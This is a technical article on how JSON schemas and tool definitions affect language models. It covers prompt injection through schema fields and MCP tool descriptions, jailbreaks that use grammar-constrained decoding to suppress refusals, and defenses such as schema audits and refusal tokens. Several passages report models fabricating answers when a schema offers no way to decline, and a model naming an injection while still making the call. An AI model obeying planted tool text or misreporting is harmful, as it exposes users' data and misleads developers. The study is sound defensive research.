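
Developers have good reasons to use fixed values, for example to identify a format's version or a record's type. Nobody mistakes these for findings, but a reader could mistake a fixed value indicating that a check took place for one. The company would do better to leave `review_note` out of the schema and have its own program add the note after a real check.

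The note's position may matter too. The model writes that someone has checked the record before it writes its decision, so that statement is already in its context when it decides. Le's results make it plausible that this would change some decisions, but the study did not test fixed values. Text that the model has to write early in an answer can also affect whether it refuses a request (see the next section).

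### Who controls the schema?

In the simplest case, a developer writes one schema and keeps it in the program's source code, where colleagues can review it. Even then, some of the text may come from elsewhere. Many developers define a data structure in their programming language and let a library generate the schema, so the model receives names they chose for internal use. Anthropic's libraries also add text to descriptions, as in the example with the minimum. The most likely problem here is carelessness, such as a note about a review that someone added for the auditors before the review existed.

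Other applications build part of the schema while they run. For example, an online marketplace that uses a model to sort complaints by shop might put the shops' names from its database in an enum, so that the model can't invent a shop. But sellers choose those names, so a seller who registers a shop under a name that is an instruction to the model has written part of the schema for every complaint, including complaints about competitors. The marketplace could use internal ID numbers as the enum values and supply the names in the message. The names would still be untrusted text, but the model would no longer have to write them, and they would stay out of any system prompt that explains the schema.

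A gateway sits between a model provider and the gateway's own customers, and might handle billing or add safety instructions. If it passes on a customer's schema unchanged, the customer controls every part in the table above. A gateway that filters only messages will miss text in the schema. On Anthropic's service, the model receives the explanation of the format in a system prompt. If that explanation includes the schema's descriptions, the customer's words end up next to the gateway's rules, where the model normally receives the operator's instructions.

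The outside company or hobbyist that runs a third-party tool server supplies its tool definitions, so neither the developer nor the user writes the schema. The developer's application passes these definitions to the model.

| Schema author | What the author could influence | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a fixed schema | The whole schema, including claims that nobody has verified | Staff and customers who rely on the records |
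| Person whose database entry becomes an enum value | One permitted answer, and possibly the model's choice among the others | The application's owner and other people on the list |
| Customer of a gateway | The whole schema, and possibly text in a system prompt | The gateway, the provider and anyone who acts on the output |
| Third-party tool server | Its tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and through them the model's use of other tools | The user whose files and accounts the agent can reach |

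A developer who wrote the whole schema can read it before release. In the other three cases, the program assembles or receives the text at runtime, and the developer may never see it. The marketplace's developer, for example, would notice the seller's instruction only by reading the schema for a live request.

### What a tool server can put in a definition

Researchers have studied the tool server more than the other cases, mostly because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a server offers the tools, and an application called a client fetches the list and gives it to the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and an input schema written in JSON Schema. It can also have a title, an output schema and annotations that describe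 the tool's behavior.

The input schema is the kind a developer would otherwise write for strict tool use. The output schema describes what the server sends back. According to Model Context Protocol, these structured results are unrelated to structured output from a model.

A server can change its list of tools at any time, so a tool's description may change after a user has approved it. Clients can ask to be notified when the list changes. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) also lets servers use any keyword from the current version of JSON Schema in their input and output schemas. This makes the protocol more expressive but gives reviewers more parts of a schema to check.

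*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, has an entry for instructions hidden anywhere in a tool's schema. The entry covers titles, default values, the `type` setting, the list of required fields and extra fields not in the original definition. Researchers at the security company CyberArk showed that an invented extra field was enough to make a model carry out malicious instructions.

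A strict client would probably reject some of these variants. JSON Schema doesn't allow a sentence in place of a type such as "string", and the vendors' APIs return an error for schemas they don't support. Titles, defaults and descriptions are harder to check because they are supposed to contain text, so a valid schema can carry an instruction in any of them.

A schema can also extract information without giving the model any explicit instruction. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) contains 405 attack tools, made by altering harmless ones in 12 ways. Some of them declare a parameter called `llm_model_name`, and the researchers checked whether the agent filled it in. A model's name is not very sensitive, but a parameter could collect more sensitive information in the same way. Strict tool use doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because the model must include any required parameter to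 complete the call, although it could supply an empty string or a made-up value.

### The protocol's own warnings

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification instructed developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior, such as annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and required applications to get the user's explicit consent before running any tool. The 2026 version makes it mandatory for clients to distrust annotations and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

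The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explain in a blog post why annotations can't provide security. One annotation indicates that a tool only reads data, and a client may use it to skip the confirmation dialog. A malicious server can set it for a tool that deletes files. The value is either true or false, so this attack doesn't require free text. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had already asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust.

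The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and let clients choose how much weight to give it. They also set cautious defaults, under which a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change data, possibly destructively, and can reach outside systems. But according to the maintainers, most clients in practice trust any server the user has installed, so the rule about untrusted servers has very little effect. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which means running a tool in an environment that limits what it can reach.

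### How often models follow text in tool definitions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test, with 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each case added a tool with a malicious description to a server's list and gave the model an ordinary user request. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the description and misused a legitimate tool, so the malicious tool never had to run.

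Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had requested succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that led the model to call an unrelated tool. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model tried to call the malicious tool itself, which the researchers did not count as a success.

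Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8b raised its attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. They attribute this to better instruction following, which is plausible because the malicious text is written as an instruction. Success rates depend heavily on the attacker's skill. An older benchmark had placed malicious texts in tool results, and when the researchers moved those texts into tool descriptions, almost none worked.

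Newer models seem to resist malicious tool descriptions better, but not uniformly. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines WebMCP, a related proposal that lets websites offer tools to an agent in the browser. It compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the five test conditions where the attack relied on the wording of a tool's description, average attack success rates against the newer models ranged from 0% to 59%. These rates were 13 to 18 points lower than for the older models in three conditions and unchanged in two. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool in three of the five conditions but called it in 38% and 50% of runs in the others. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself succeeded at least 94% of the time on average against the newer models, so better judgment about descriptions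 did little to stop them.

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that fetches the tool definitions and passes them to the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether frameworks offer any protection. They combined 12 frameworks, counting OpenAI's plain API as one, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run and set up a harmless server to record any data sent to it.

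Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, or 2,113 in total. In about 65% of these, the agent issued the attacker's tool call, but the researchers could not confirm any further effect. In 23% it also contacted the attacker's server, and in 12% (roughly 256 runs) the server received the secret data. Even without confirmed damage, an agent that issues such a call has already failed to tell the server's text from the user's wishes.

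Nine of the frameworks had success rates between 23% and 26%, with no statistically significant difference among them. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all 12 and found no deliberate defense against malicious tool definitions. Pydantic AI and AG2 did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which lowered its rate to 16.6%, and AG2 restricts how it runs tools, which lowered its rate to 4.6%.

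The choice of model mattered far more, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Only 8 of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the malicious description. This is a large change from the refusal rates in MCPTox, though the two sets of attacks differ. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call, so a developer who read only the model's commentary could conclude that the attack had failed.

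These rates don't measure the risk of each schema part separately. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 used the tool's main description, and some of the rest used tool results or notifications instead of the tool's definition. In the code review, Shaikh and Montaruli found that the frameworks insert both the tool's description and the descriptions inside its input schema into the model's context without checking them.

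They reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. The protocol's documents leave the client to decide what to trust, and the frameworks for building clients pass the text through. Unless the model happens to resist, whoever installs the server has to read the tool's definition, but that person may see only its name and a confirmation button.

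## What happens to refusals when the answer must fit a schema?

A model usually refuses a request by writing a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A strict schema may not allow that sentence. The service must then either let the model break the format or make it answer within the schema, even if it would otherwise have declined.

### Why a refusal may not fit

Suppose someone asks the support program from the first section to write a threatening letter to a courier. Without a schema, the model assigns a probability of 95% to "I", which would begin a refusal, and 1% to an opening brace. The ticket schema permits only the brace as the first token, so the mask raises its probability from 1% to 100%, regardless of the model's strong tendency to refuse.

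If the grammar allows none of the refusals a model has learned to write, more safety training of the same kind won't help, because it only raises the probability of refusals that the grammar blocks.

The ticket schema isn't quite that strict, because `summary` accepts any text. The model could return this answer:

```json
{"category": "other", "priority": "low", "summary": "I can't help with writing threats."}
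```

This is a refusal but also a valid ticket, so the program will file it like any other, and an employee may mistake the summary for something the customer wrote. If the schema had only enumerated fields, the model could not have expressed the refusal.

Even if the schema has a free-text field, the model may not use it to refuse. By the time it reaches `summary`, it has already written a brace, two field names and two labels, and training data probably contains very few refusals that begin that way.

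### Why the first words matter

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced most of this training's effect to the first few tokens of an answer. They sent 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

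The researchers then took the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, and supplied the start of a refusal. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its effect by changing only the opening.

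To find out whether it had done so, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position k in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(k) = Σ p_safe(t) log [p_safe(t) / p_base(t)]

The divergence is a sum over every token t that could come next, and it is zero if the safety-trained model and the base model make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment, and found that the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% when an answer did not open with a refusal.

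They gave two reasons why training produces this pattern. People who write example answers for training almost never write one that starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, doesn't make up for this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening from which it could learn to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) added a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They prove that if, after the first few tokens of a refusal, the base model already gives each following token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This gradient determines how much training can change the predictions. If ε is 0.005, the limit is a tenth of C. Training therefore changes mainly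 the opening, where the base model's predictions are still uncertain.

When they measured these probabilities in two Llama models, the values rose sharply after the opening but reached only about 0.5. At that level the limit equals C and no longer restricts anything, so the measurements support the general idea better than they support the formula. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can abandon a refusal partway through, so a safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

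Other work also suggests that the early stages of generation matter for safety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal word usually falls within the first 20 tokens. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, and found that the earliest passes had the most influence on safety. *First Token Matters* (2026) links unsafe answers from reasoning models to changes in an internal refusal signal when the model begins to reason. In one of the models tested, though, the signal also dropped for harmless requests.

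A schema controls this early part of the answer more tightly than any other part. In the ticket, roughly 15 tokens come before the first character of `summary`, and the model chooses only a category and a priority in them. If refusals normally begin within the first 20 tokens, most of that window has passed before the model can write free text.

It is harder to tell how shallow the training of the largest commercial models still is, because vendors don't publish the base versions that outsiders would need to repeat the comparison. Safe behavior also doesn't have to depend on a stock phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the refusals in training data into statements of refusal and the reasons for them. Training on the reasons alone reduced unnecessary refusals and rarely made a model less safe, while the stock statements encouraged models to react to superficial cues. The study was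 about unnecessary refusals rather than schemas, but a model that has learned to give reasons might decline more easily inside a text field.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic report a refusal

Both companies resolve the conflict by letting a refusal break the schema, but they report it to the developer's program in different ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A separate `refusal` field or content item | A stop reason with the value `refusal` |
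| Format of the refusal | Need not follow the schema | May not match the schema |
| What the program should check first | Whether the response contains a refusal | The stop reason |

OpenAI keeps the refusal apart from the parsed answer. In its older Chat Completions API, the message has an extra field called `refusal`. In the newer Responses API, the output is a list of items, and a refusal is an item with its own type. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because a program can detect a refusal without interpreting any text.

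This requires the developer to write a second path through the code. A program that reads the parsed answer without checking for a refusal will find nothing there when the model refuses. Programs that display an answer as it arrives also have to handle refusals as a separate kind of event. OpenAI's example code for JSON mode covers another case, in which a content filter stops the model partway and leaves incomplete JSON. The API reports this as `content_filter`, not as a refusal, so a program that checks only for refusals will miss it.

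Anthropic gives the refusal message precedence over the schema. The response still has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, so monitoring that counts only failed requests will miss refusals. Anthropic also bills the customer for the tokens generated. A program that tries to parse the text before checking the stop reason may get an error that looks like a formatting fault. If the developer has set it to retry after such errors, it will send the refused request again, and the customer will pay for each attempt.

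A schema can also cause a refusal unrelated to the user's request. Anthropic warns that a field for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning might lead to a refusal of the type `reasoning_extraction`, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. The long field name in Le's mathematics experiment specified all reasoning and intermediate steps, so a developer who copied it to improve accuracy might get refusals on harmless questions.

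Anthropic also doesn't let developers combine JSON outputs with prefilling, where the developer writes the start of the model's answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues had pointed to Claude's prefilling feature as a risk for models with shallow safety training. Anthropic lists the restriction as a compatibility limit and doesn't mention safety. The restriction removes one way to set the opening of an answer, but the schema still determines the first field name.

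To let a model refuse while a mask restricts its output, a service might add refusals to the grammar or use a separate classifier to stop the answer. These designs would fail in different ways. For example, if the grammar allowed a refusal only in place of the opening brace, the model could not refuse once it had started filling in the fields. Customers can't tell from either company's guide which design that company uses.

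Developers who use Gemini should look up how Google's API signals a refusal before they reuse code written for either of these services. Organizations that run open models themselves have to check how their serving software handles refusals. A plain grammar engine enforces only the schema, so a refusal is possible only if the schema has a place for it.

### What models do when a form has no place for "no"

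*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested a closely related case where a model should decline because it lacks evidence, not because the request is harmful. The study gave 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in free text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON whose required fields had no such option. Any definite answer was invented, and the table shows how often the four commercial models gave one.

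| Model | Free text | JSON with a way to decline | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when it was able to decline, but always invented one when it wasn't. Haiku and Opus had low rates in the last column mostly because they broke the format. Haiku wrote an explanation instead of the JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. The program then receives an honest answer that it can't parse, a problem Usman calls the refusal tax.

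In a second test, the models had to report what a customer said in a support call that nobody had transcribed. None of the three Claude models invented anything. Opus returned valid JSON with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason, which a program could have read even though it didn't match the schema. GPT-5.5 reported a sentiment such as "frustrated" in all 20 trials, but wrote in the free-text field for a quotation that none was available.

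Usman asked the commercial models for JSON only in the prompt, so they could break the format. Schema enforcement would have blocked both Haiku's explanations and Opus's own format, unless the vendor's service had treated them as refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic say their refusal signals are for safety, so a model that merely lacks evidence may not trigger them.

Usman enforced the schema on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no way to decline, they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. Adding an option to decline did not change that result. The models never used it in the three fields that mattered, in 40 trials each, although two of them sometimes used it in a less important field. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that small models rarely give the option a high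 probability in any field.

OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and may make up values if the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests using the prompt to tell the model to return empty values or a specific sentence in such cases. That can work only if the schema permits those values. When Usman told GPT-5.5 not to infer a sentiment but still required one from a fixed list, the model invented one in all ten trials.

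Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found the same tendency with harmful requests: many of the 14 models they tested refused less often when the format offered no way to decline. Adding an explicit option to refuse brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero for several of the stronger models but helped others less. The study requested the format in the prompt and did not enforce it with a grammar, so its results show how models respond to being asked for a format, not how they behave under a token mask.

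Developers can therefore improve matters by giving the model a way to decline within the schema. The ticket schema could begin with this field:

```json
"status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["answered", "declined", "not enough information"]
}
```

The refusal field should probably come first, so that the model can decline before it has to choose a category. This follows from the research on first words, but neither Usman nor Chen and colleagues report testing the field's position. The other fields must then accept `null`, JSON's empty value, or the model will have to fill them even when it declines. Anthropic's service allows at most 16 fields with more than one type per request, and each field that accepts `null` in addition to another type counts toward that limit. OpenAI requires the top level of a schema to be a single object, so the developer can't instead offer two complete formats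 there, one for tickets and one for refusals.

A `status` field supplements the vendor's refusal signal, so the program has to check both. Developers should also test how often their model uses the new option, because small open models may not use it.

### What happens when an attacker controls the schema

This section has so far assumed that the schema's author wants honest answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that an attacker who controlled the schema defeated the safeguards of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in 94.3% to 99.5% of benchmark requests. Each figure is one model's average over five public sets of harmful requests, and the tests included no check on the schema.

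*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports a related weakness when output is limited to program code. Across five models tested through commercial APIs, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 22.0% to 67.4%. GPT-5's rate rose from about 32% to between 50% and 55%. The researchers attribute the weakness to safety training that taught models to refuse in sentences, which they can't do when limited to code.

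The two GPT-5 figures are far apart, but the papers used different requests, constraints and judges. The second paper is independent evidence of the general problem, because a different group found it under a different kind of constraint, but it doesn't replicate the first paper's rates.

Both papers used a language model to judge whether answers were harmful, GPT-4o in the first and a DeepSeek model in the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained specific harmful content, which is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal. But they attribute some figures in a separate comparison to a judge model that failed to interpret the text it was given. Zhang, Lu and Li also had their judge assess whether the code did what was requested. By that measure, the average rose from 11.0% to 36.6%, so much of the code the judge rated harmful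 would not have worked as requested.

Some of the benchmark requests are also fairly mild, or at least ones that models answer anyway. GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 1.2% to 33.9% of cases, depending on the benchmark, when the requests were sent directly without a schema, so a success rate near 100% includes some requests that needed no attack. But on the benchmark with the 1.2% rate, the attack raised GPT-4o's rate to 99.8%, and errors by the judge could not plausibly explain such a large increase.

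The attacker must be able to submit a whole schema. Direct API customers and some gateway customers can do this, but visitors to a website with a fixed schema cannot. The results don't measure what someone could do by controlling only part of a schema, such as a single enum value. The main risk is that people with API access obtain harmful content, and it falls mostly on the provider and on the people the content could hurt.

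Neither paper tested Anthropic's models. Zhang, Li and colleagues left them out because Anthropic's public API did not offer schema enforcement at the time, though it now does. Anthropic's rule that refusals override the schema may protect its models, but the rule applies only after a model refuses and doesn't show how often a model still refuses when someone else has written the schema.

Zhang, Li and colleagues informed OpenAI and Google of the vulnerability in early 2025. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged it. The researchers state that they can't see what OpenAI and Google have changed. The attack still worked on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, several months after the disclosure, despite any fixes OpenAI had made by the time of the test.

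The vendors have since released newer models. OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, a newer model than any from OpenAI in either paper. Better safety training might have lowered the rates, but greater ability could have raised them. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the somewhat lower rate they measured for GPT-4o-mini to weaker reasoning, not to better safeguards.

A provider or gateway that accepts customer schemas can measure their effect on refusals by running its usual refusal tests twice, once in free text and once with schema enforcement. If the model refuses less often with enforcement, the free-text results overstate how safe the service is for customers who send schemas.

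## What can providers check, and how well do the checks work?

A provider whose model refuses less often under a schema can intervene before, during or after generation. The provider can also restrict who may send a schema. On Google Cloud, structured output for Claude models stays off until the customer's organization allows it through a policy setting. This lets a company control its staff's use of the feature, but it won't stop a malicious customer who administers the account.

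### Auditing the schema

A guard model that reads only the prompt misses harmful text in the schema. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested JBShield, a defense that checks the model's internal state for signs of an attack while the model processes the prompt. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, JBShield cut the success rates of five prompt-based attacks to below 1%. When the harmful text was in the schema instead, JBShield did not change the success rates.

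To audit a schema, the service sends the schema's text to a guard model before compiling the grammar and rejects the request if the guard flags it. Tests of this check used Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o as guards, with requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The table shows how many attacks each guard caught.

| What the guard read | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o |
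|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only, harmful text in plain words | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Schema only, meaning not visible in the schema or the prompt alone | 1.5–6.5% | 0% | 5.3–17.7% |
| Schema and prompt together, same kind of attack | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |

The first row is encouraging because plainly worded text is the easiest kind of attack to produce, but the figures depend on the benchmark. On SorryBench, another set of requests, attacks on three commercial models succeeded 90% to 96% of the time without Llama Guard and 16% to 17% of the time with it. This implies the guard caught only about 83% of them.

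Auditing schemas takes fairly little computation, because software usually sends the same schema many times and a provider could audit each one once and store the verdict. The provider should not simply store the verdict with the compiled grammar, since the grammar may stay the same when a description in the schema changes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also suggest rules that take less computation, such as flagging a schema that has an unusual amount of fixed text or doesn't suit the prompt. These rules would also flag some honest customers' schemas. An online shop might list hundreds of products in an enum, and a company that moderates messages needs labels such as "phishing" and "scam", as in Google's example. The published detection rates don't include the share of harmless schemas that each guard would have rejected, so a provider can't tell whether the guard would reject too many of them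 to be practical.

### Auditing the schema and prompt together

An attacker can arrange a request so that neither the schema nor the prompt looks harmful alone. In a joint audit, the guard model examines both texts to judge what they would produce together. The researchers built this audit by adapting SelfDefend, an existing defense in which one language model checks requests to another, and used GPT-4o as the checker.

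No guard caught more than 28.6% of these attacks. The adapted SelfDefend caught 24.2% according to the paper's table, but 18.5% according to its text.

The researchers calculated the success rates with a guard in place from the detection rates:

success with guard = (1 − detection rate) × success without guard

This assumes that a guard is as likely to catch an attack that would have worked as one that would have failed. If clumsy attacks are both easier to spot and less likely to work, the true success rates are somewhat higher than the formula gives.

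Detection rates may be low because the guard has to work out how the model will interpret the two texts, which can take as much reasoning ability as the model itself needs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model often failed to follow these requests, and the attack succeeded against it only 24% of the time. A small guard may therefore miss a meaning that a larger model recovers easily. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably be a better auditor, but the models that need protection have improved too. Using an equally capable model as the guard could also double the cost of a short request.

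Long conversations make a joint audit more expensive. Detection fell to 5.3% or less when the relevant text didn't all arrive in the same request, because the guard checked each request separately. It could reread the whole conversation at every turn instead. If each turn adds m tokens, the guard will have read this many after n turns:

m × n(n + 1) / 2

At 1,000 tokens per turn, a 50-turn conversation contains 50,000 tokens, but a guard that rereads the whole conversation at each turn processes 1,275,000. Caching would reduce the computation, but the guard would still have to find a few relevant words in a long history. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider such an audit impractical for live services. It might still suit a provider that checks a small sample of conversations afterwards, or only those of new customers.

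### Safety training that holds under a constraint

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse in sentences, which a schema may not allow. Circuit Breakers, an alternative training method, redirects the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) when they begin to correspond to harmful content. A harmful answer then becomes incoherent, even if the model has already started writing it.

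Zhang, Li and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with a public version trained in this way. They sent both models 50 AdvBench requests and used XGrammar to enforce the schemas.

| Attack | Success against original model | Success with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| Harmful text in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Both combined | 94% | 78% |

Circuit Breakers thus prevented most of the schema attacks that would otherwise have worked, but very few of the combined ones. The researchers think the prompt in the combined attack kept the harmful representation from forming, so the training had nothing to redirect. The 32% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 requests, and its 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 46%.

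The grammar also limits the method. Without a schema, a model can end its answer when it detects harmful content, but a strict engine forces it to finish the JSON. The model can at most write something useless, so a program may receive valid JSON with nonsense in its text fields.

To find out whether the training harmed normal use, the researchers took 50 harmless schemas from each of four difficulty tiers in JSONSchemaBench and measured the share of valid outputs, which is a weak test of usefulness. The share stayed at 84% on the trivial and medium tiers and fell from 76% to 74% on the easy tier. On the hardest tier it rose from 48% to 54%, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that the rates match within two percentage points. The discrepancy matters little because it favors the defense and amounts to three schemas out of 50, which could easily be chance.

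#### CodeShield

In a 2026 paper, Zhang, Lu and Li found that limiting a model to program code weakens its refusals, and they developed a defense called CodeShield. CodeShield trains a model to respond to harmful coding requests with harmless, unrelated code, which they call honeypot code, when it can't refuse in words.

The training uses Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer one of each pair. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes this loss:

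L = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = β log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

Here p_old is the probability of an answer under the original model, p_new is its probability under the model in training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

CodeShield trains the model on two types of preference pairs. One teaches it to prefer a written refusal to harmless code, and the other to prefer harmless code to harmful code. The model should therefore still refuse in free text. When a grammar excludes the refusal, harmless code should be the most likely remaining answer. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers describe the harmless code as a fallback for this situation only.

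Masking doesn't guarantee this result, because the training compares whole answers and a mask can distort the ratio between them. Providers can find out whether the preference remains only by testing.

The researchers collected 2,000 harmful coding requests and paired each with five random snippets from a public collection of ordinary code, for a total of 20,000 pairs. They varied the snippets because a model that always falls back on the same harmless pattern is safe only as long as the grammar allows that pattern. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their programming ability.

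They then tested three open models with a standard Python grammar enforced. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over two benchmarks. The middle column shows results for models trained on the same requests to prefer only written refusals.

| Model | Original | Refusal training only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
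| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

For the Qwen coding model, refusal training made almost no difference under the grammar, although it cut the rate in free text from 28.4% to 5.4%. This is good evidence that more of the usual safety training doesn't solve the problem. Refusal training helped the other two models more, but their rates stayed well above 40%.

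CodeShield also made all three models safer in free text, though not equally. Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests in free text, four times its rate under the grammar. Before CodeShield, this model had been more dangerous under the grammar than in free text.

The effect on ordinary programming varied by model. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for the Qwen coding model and rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, a drop of about one-eighth. Zhang, Lu and Li call the overall effect acceptable, but a company that sells a coding assistant might find the Llama model's drop too large. Refusal training alone lowered that model's score even further, so the harmless code probably didn't cause the drop.

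The researchers also let another language model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds to try to exclude the harmless answers. The rate of harmful answers rose in four of the six tests and fell in two, and the highest rate was 12.6%. They counted only the answer from the final round. A real attacker would keep a harmful answer from any round, so these rates probably understate the risk.

The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the judge model agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 sampled answers. That much disagreement makes it hard to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 10%, but it can't explain a fall from 83% to under 6%.

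With CodeShield, if the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the developer's program receives working code that does something else, with no sign that the model refused. The same approach would be worse for ordinary JSON. In the refund schema, a harmless value chosen at random might be "approve", and the program would issue the refund.

### Refusal signals that no grammar can exclude

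The program has to be able to recognize a refusal under a schema. One way is to reserve a token that means "refuse" and never mask it. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose such a token, along with a marker for unsafe content that the grammar ignores, but they only outline the idea.

In the example of the threatening letter, the model gave 95% to the start of a refusal and 1% to an opening brace. Suppose the service had trained the model to give that 95% to a reserved refusal token instead. The mask would permit both this token and the brace, and renormalization would raise the refusal token's probability to 0.95 / 0.96, or about 99%. The service would then stop generating, discard any unfinished JSON and report a refusal to the program.

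The token adds almost no computation, but the model has to learn to use it anywhere in an answer. If the training covered only the first position, a schema could still force the model past the point where it would refuse, as it does now. The token also would not protect an open-weight model on a user's own machine, because the user can change the engine to mask the token.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, developed a related method and tested it on three small open models. They trained each model to predict a special token, the red flag, whenever it was writing something harmful or about to do so. The training goal has three weighted parts:

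L = a₁L_flag + a₂D_after + a₃D_harmless

L_flag rewards the model for predicting the red flag in harmful answers. The other two terms, both Kullback–Leibler divergences (the measure from the previous section), keep the model close to its original behavior after a red flag and in harmless conversations. The model therefore learns to label harmful text without having to replace it with a refusal.

The method can work even if the model never writes the red flag token, because the provider can read the token's probability at each step and intervene when it passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. The model computes its probabilities before the engine applies the mask, so a provider could read the token's probability even if the grammar excluded the token.

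Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method against attacks such as prefilling and repeated sampling, but they don't list schemas among them. Prefilling is the closest comparison because it also forces text into the answer. In that test, the provider could check the red flag's probability throughout the supplied text, and it could presumably do the same for text that a schema forces. But a schema also changes the context for the model's predictions, so the thresholds would need new tests. The method also requires the provider to control the output, since someone who runs the model privately can ignore the flag.

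Anthropic already sends a refusal signal outside the answer's text. According to its *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and can stop it for a policy violation. The response then carries the stop reason `refusal`, with a policy category and an explanation. A grammar can't exclude this signal, because the grammar controls only the answer's text.

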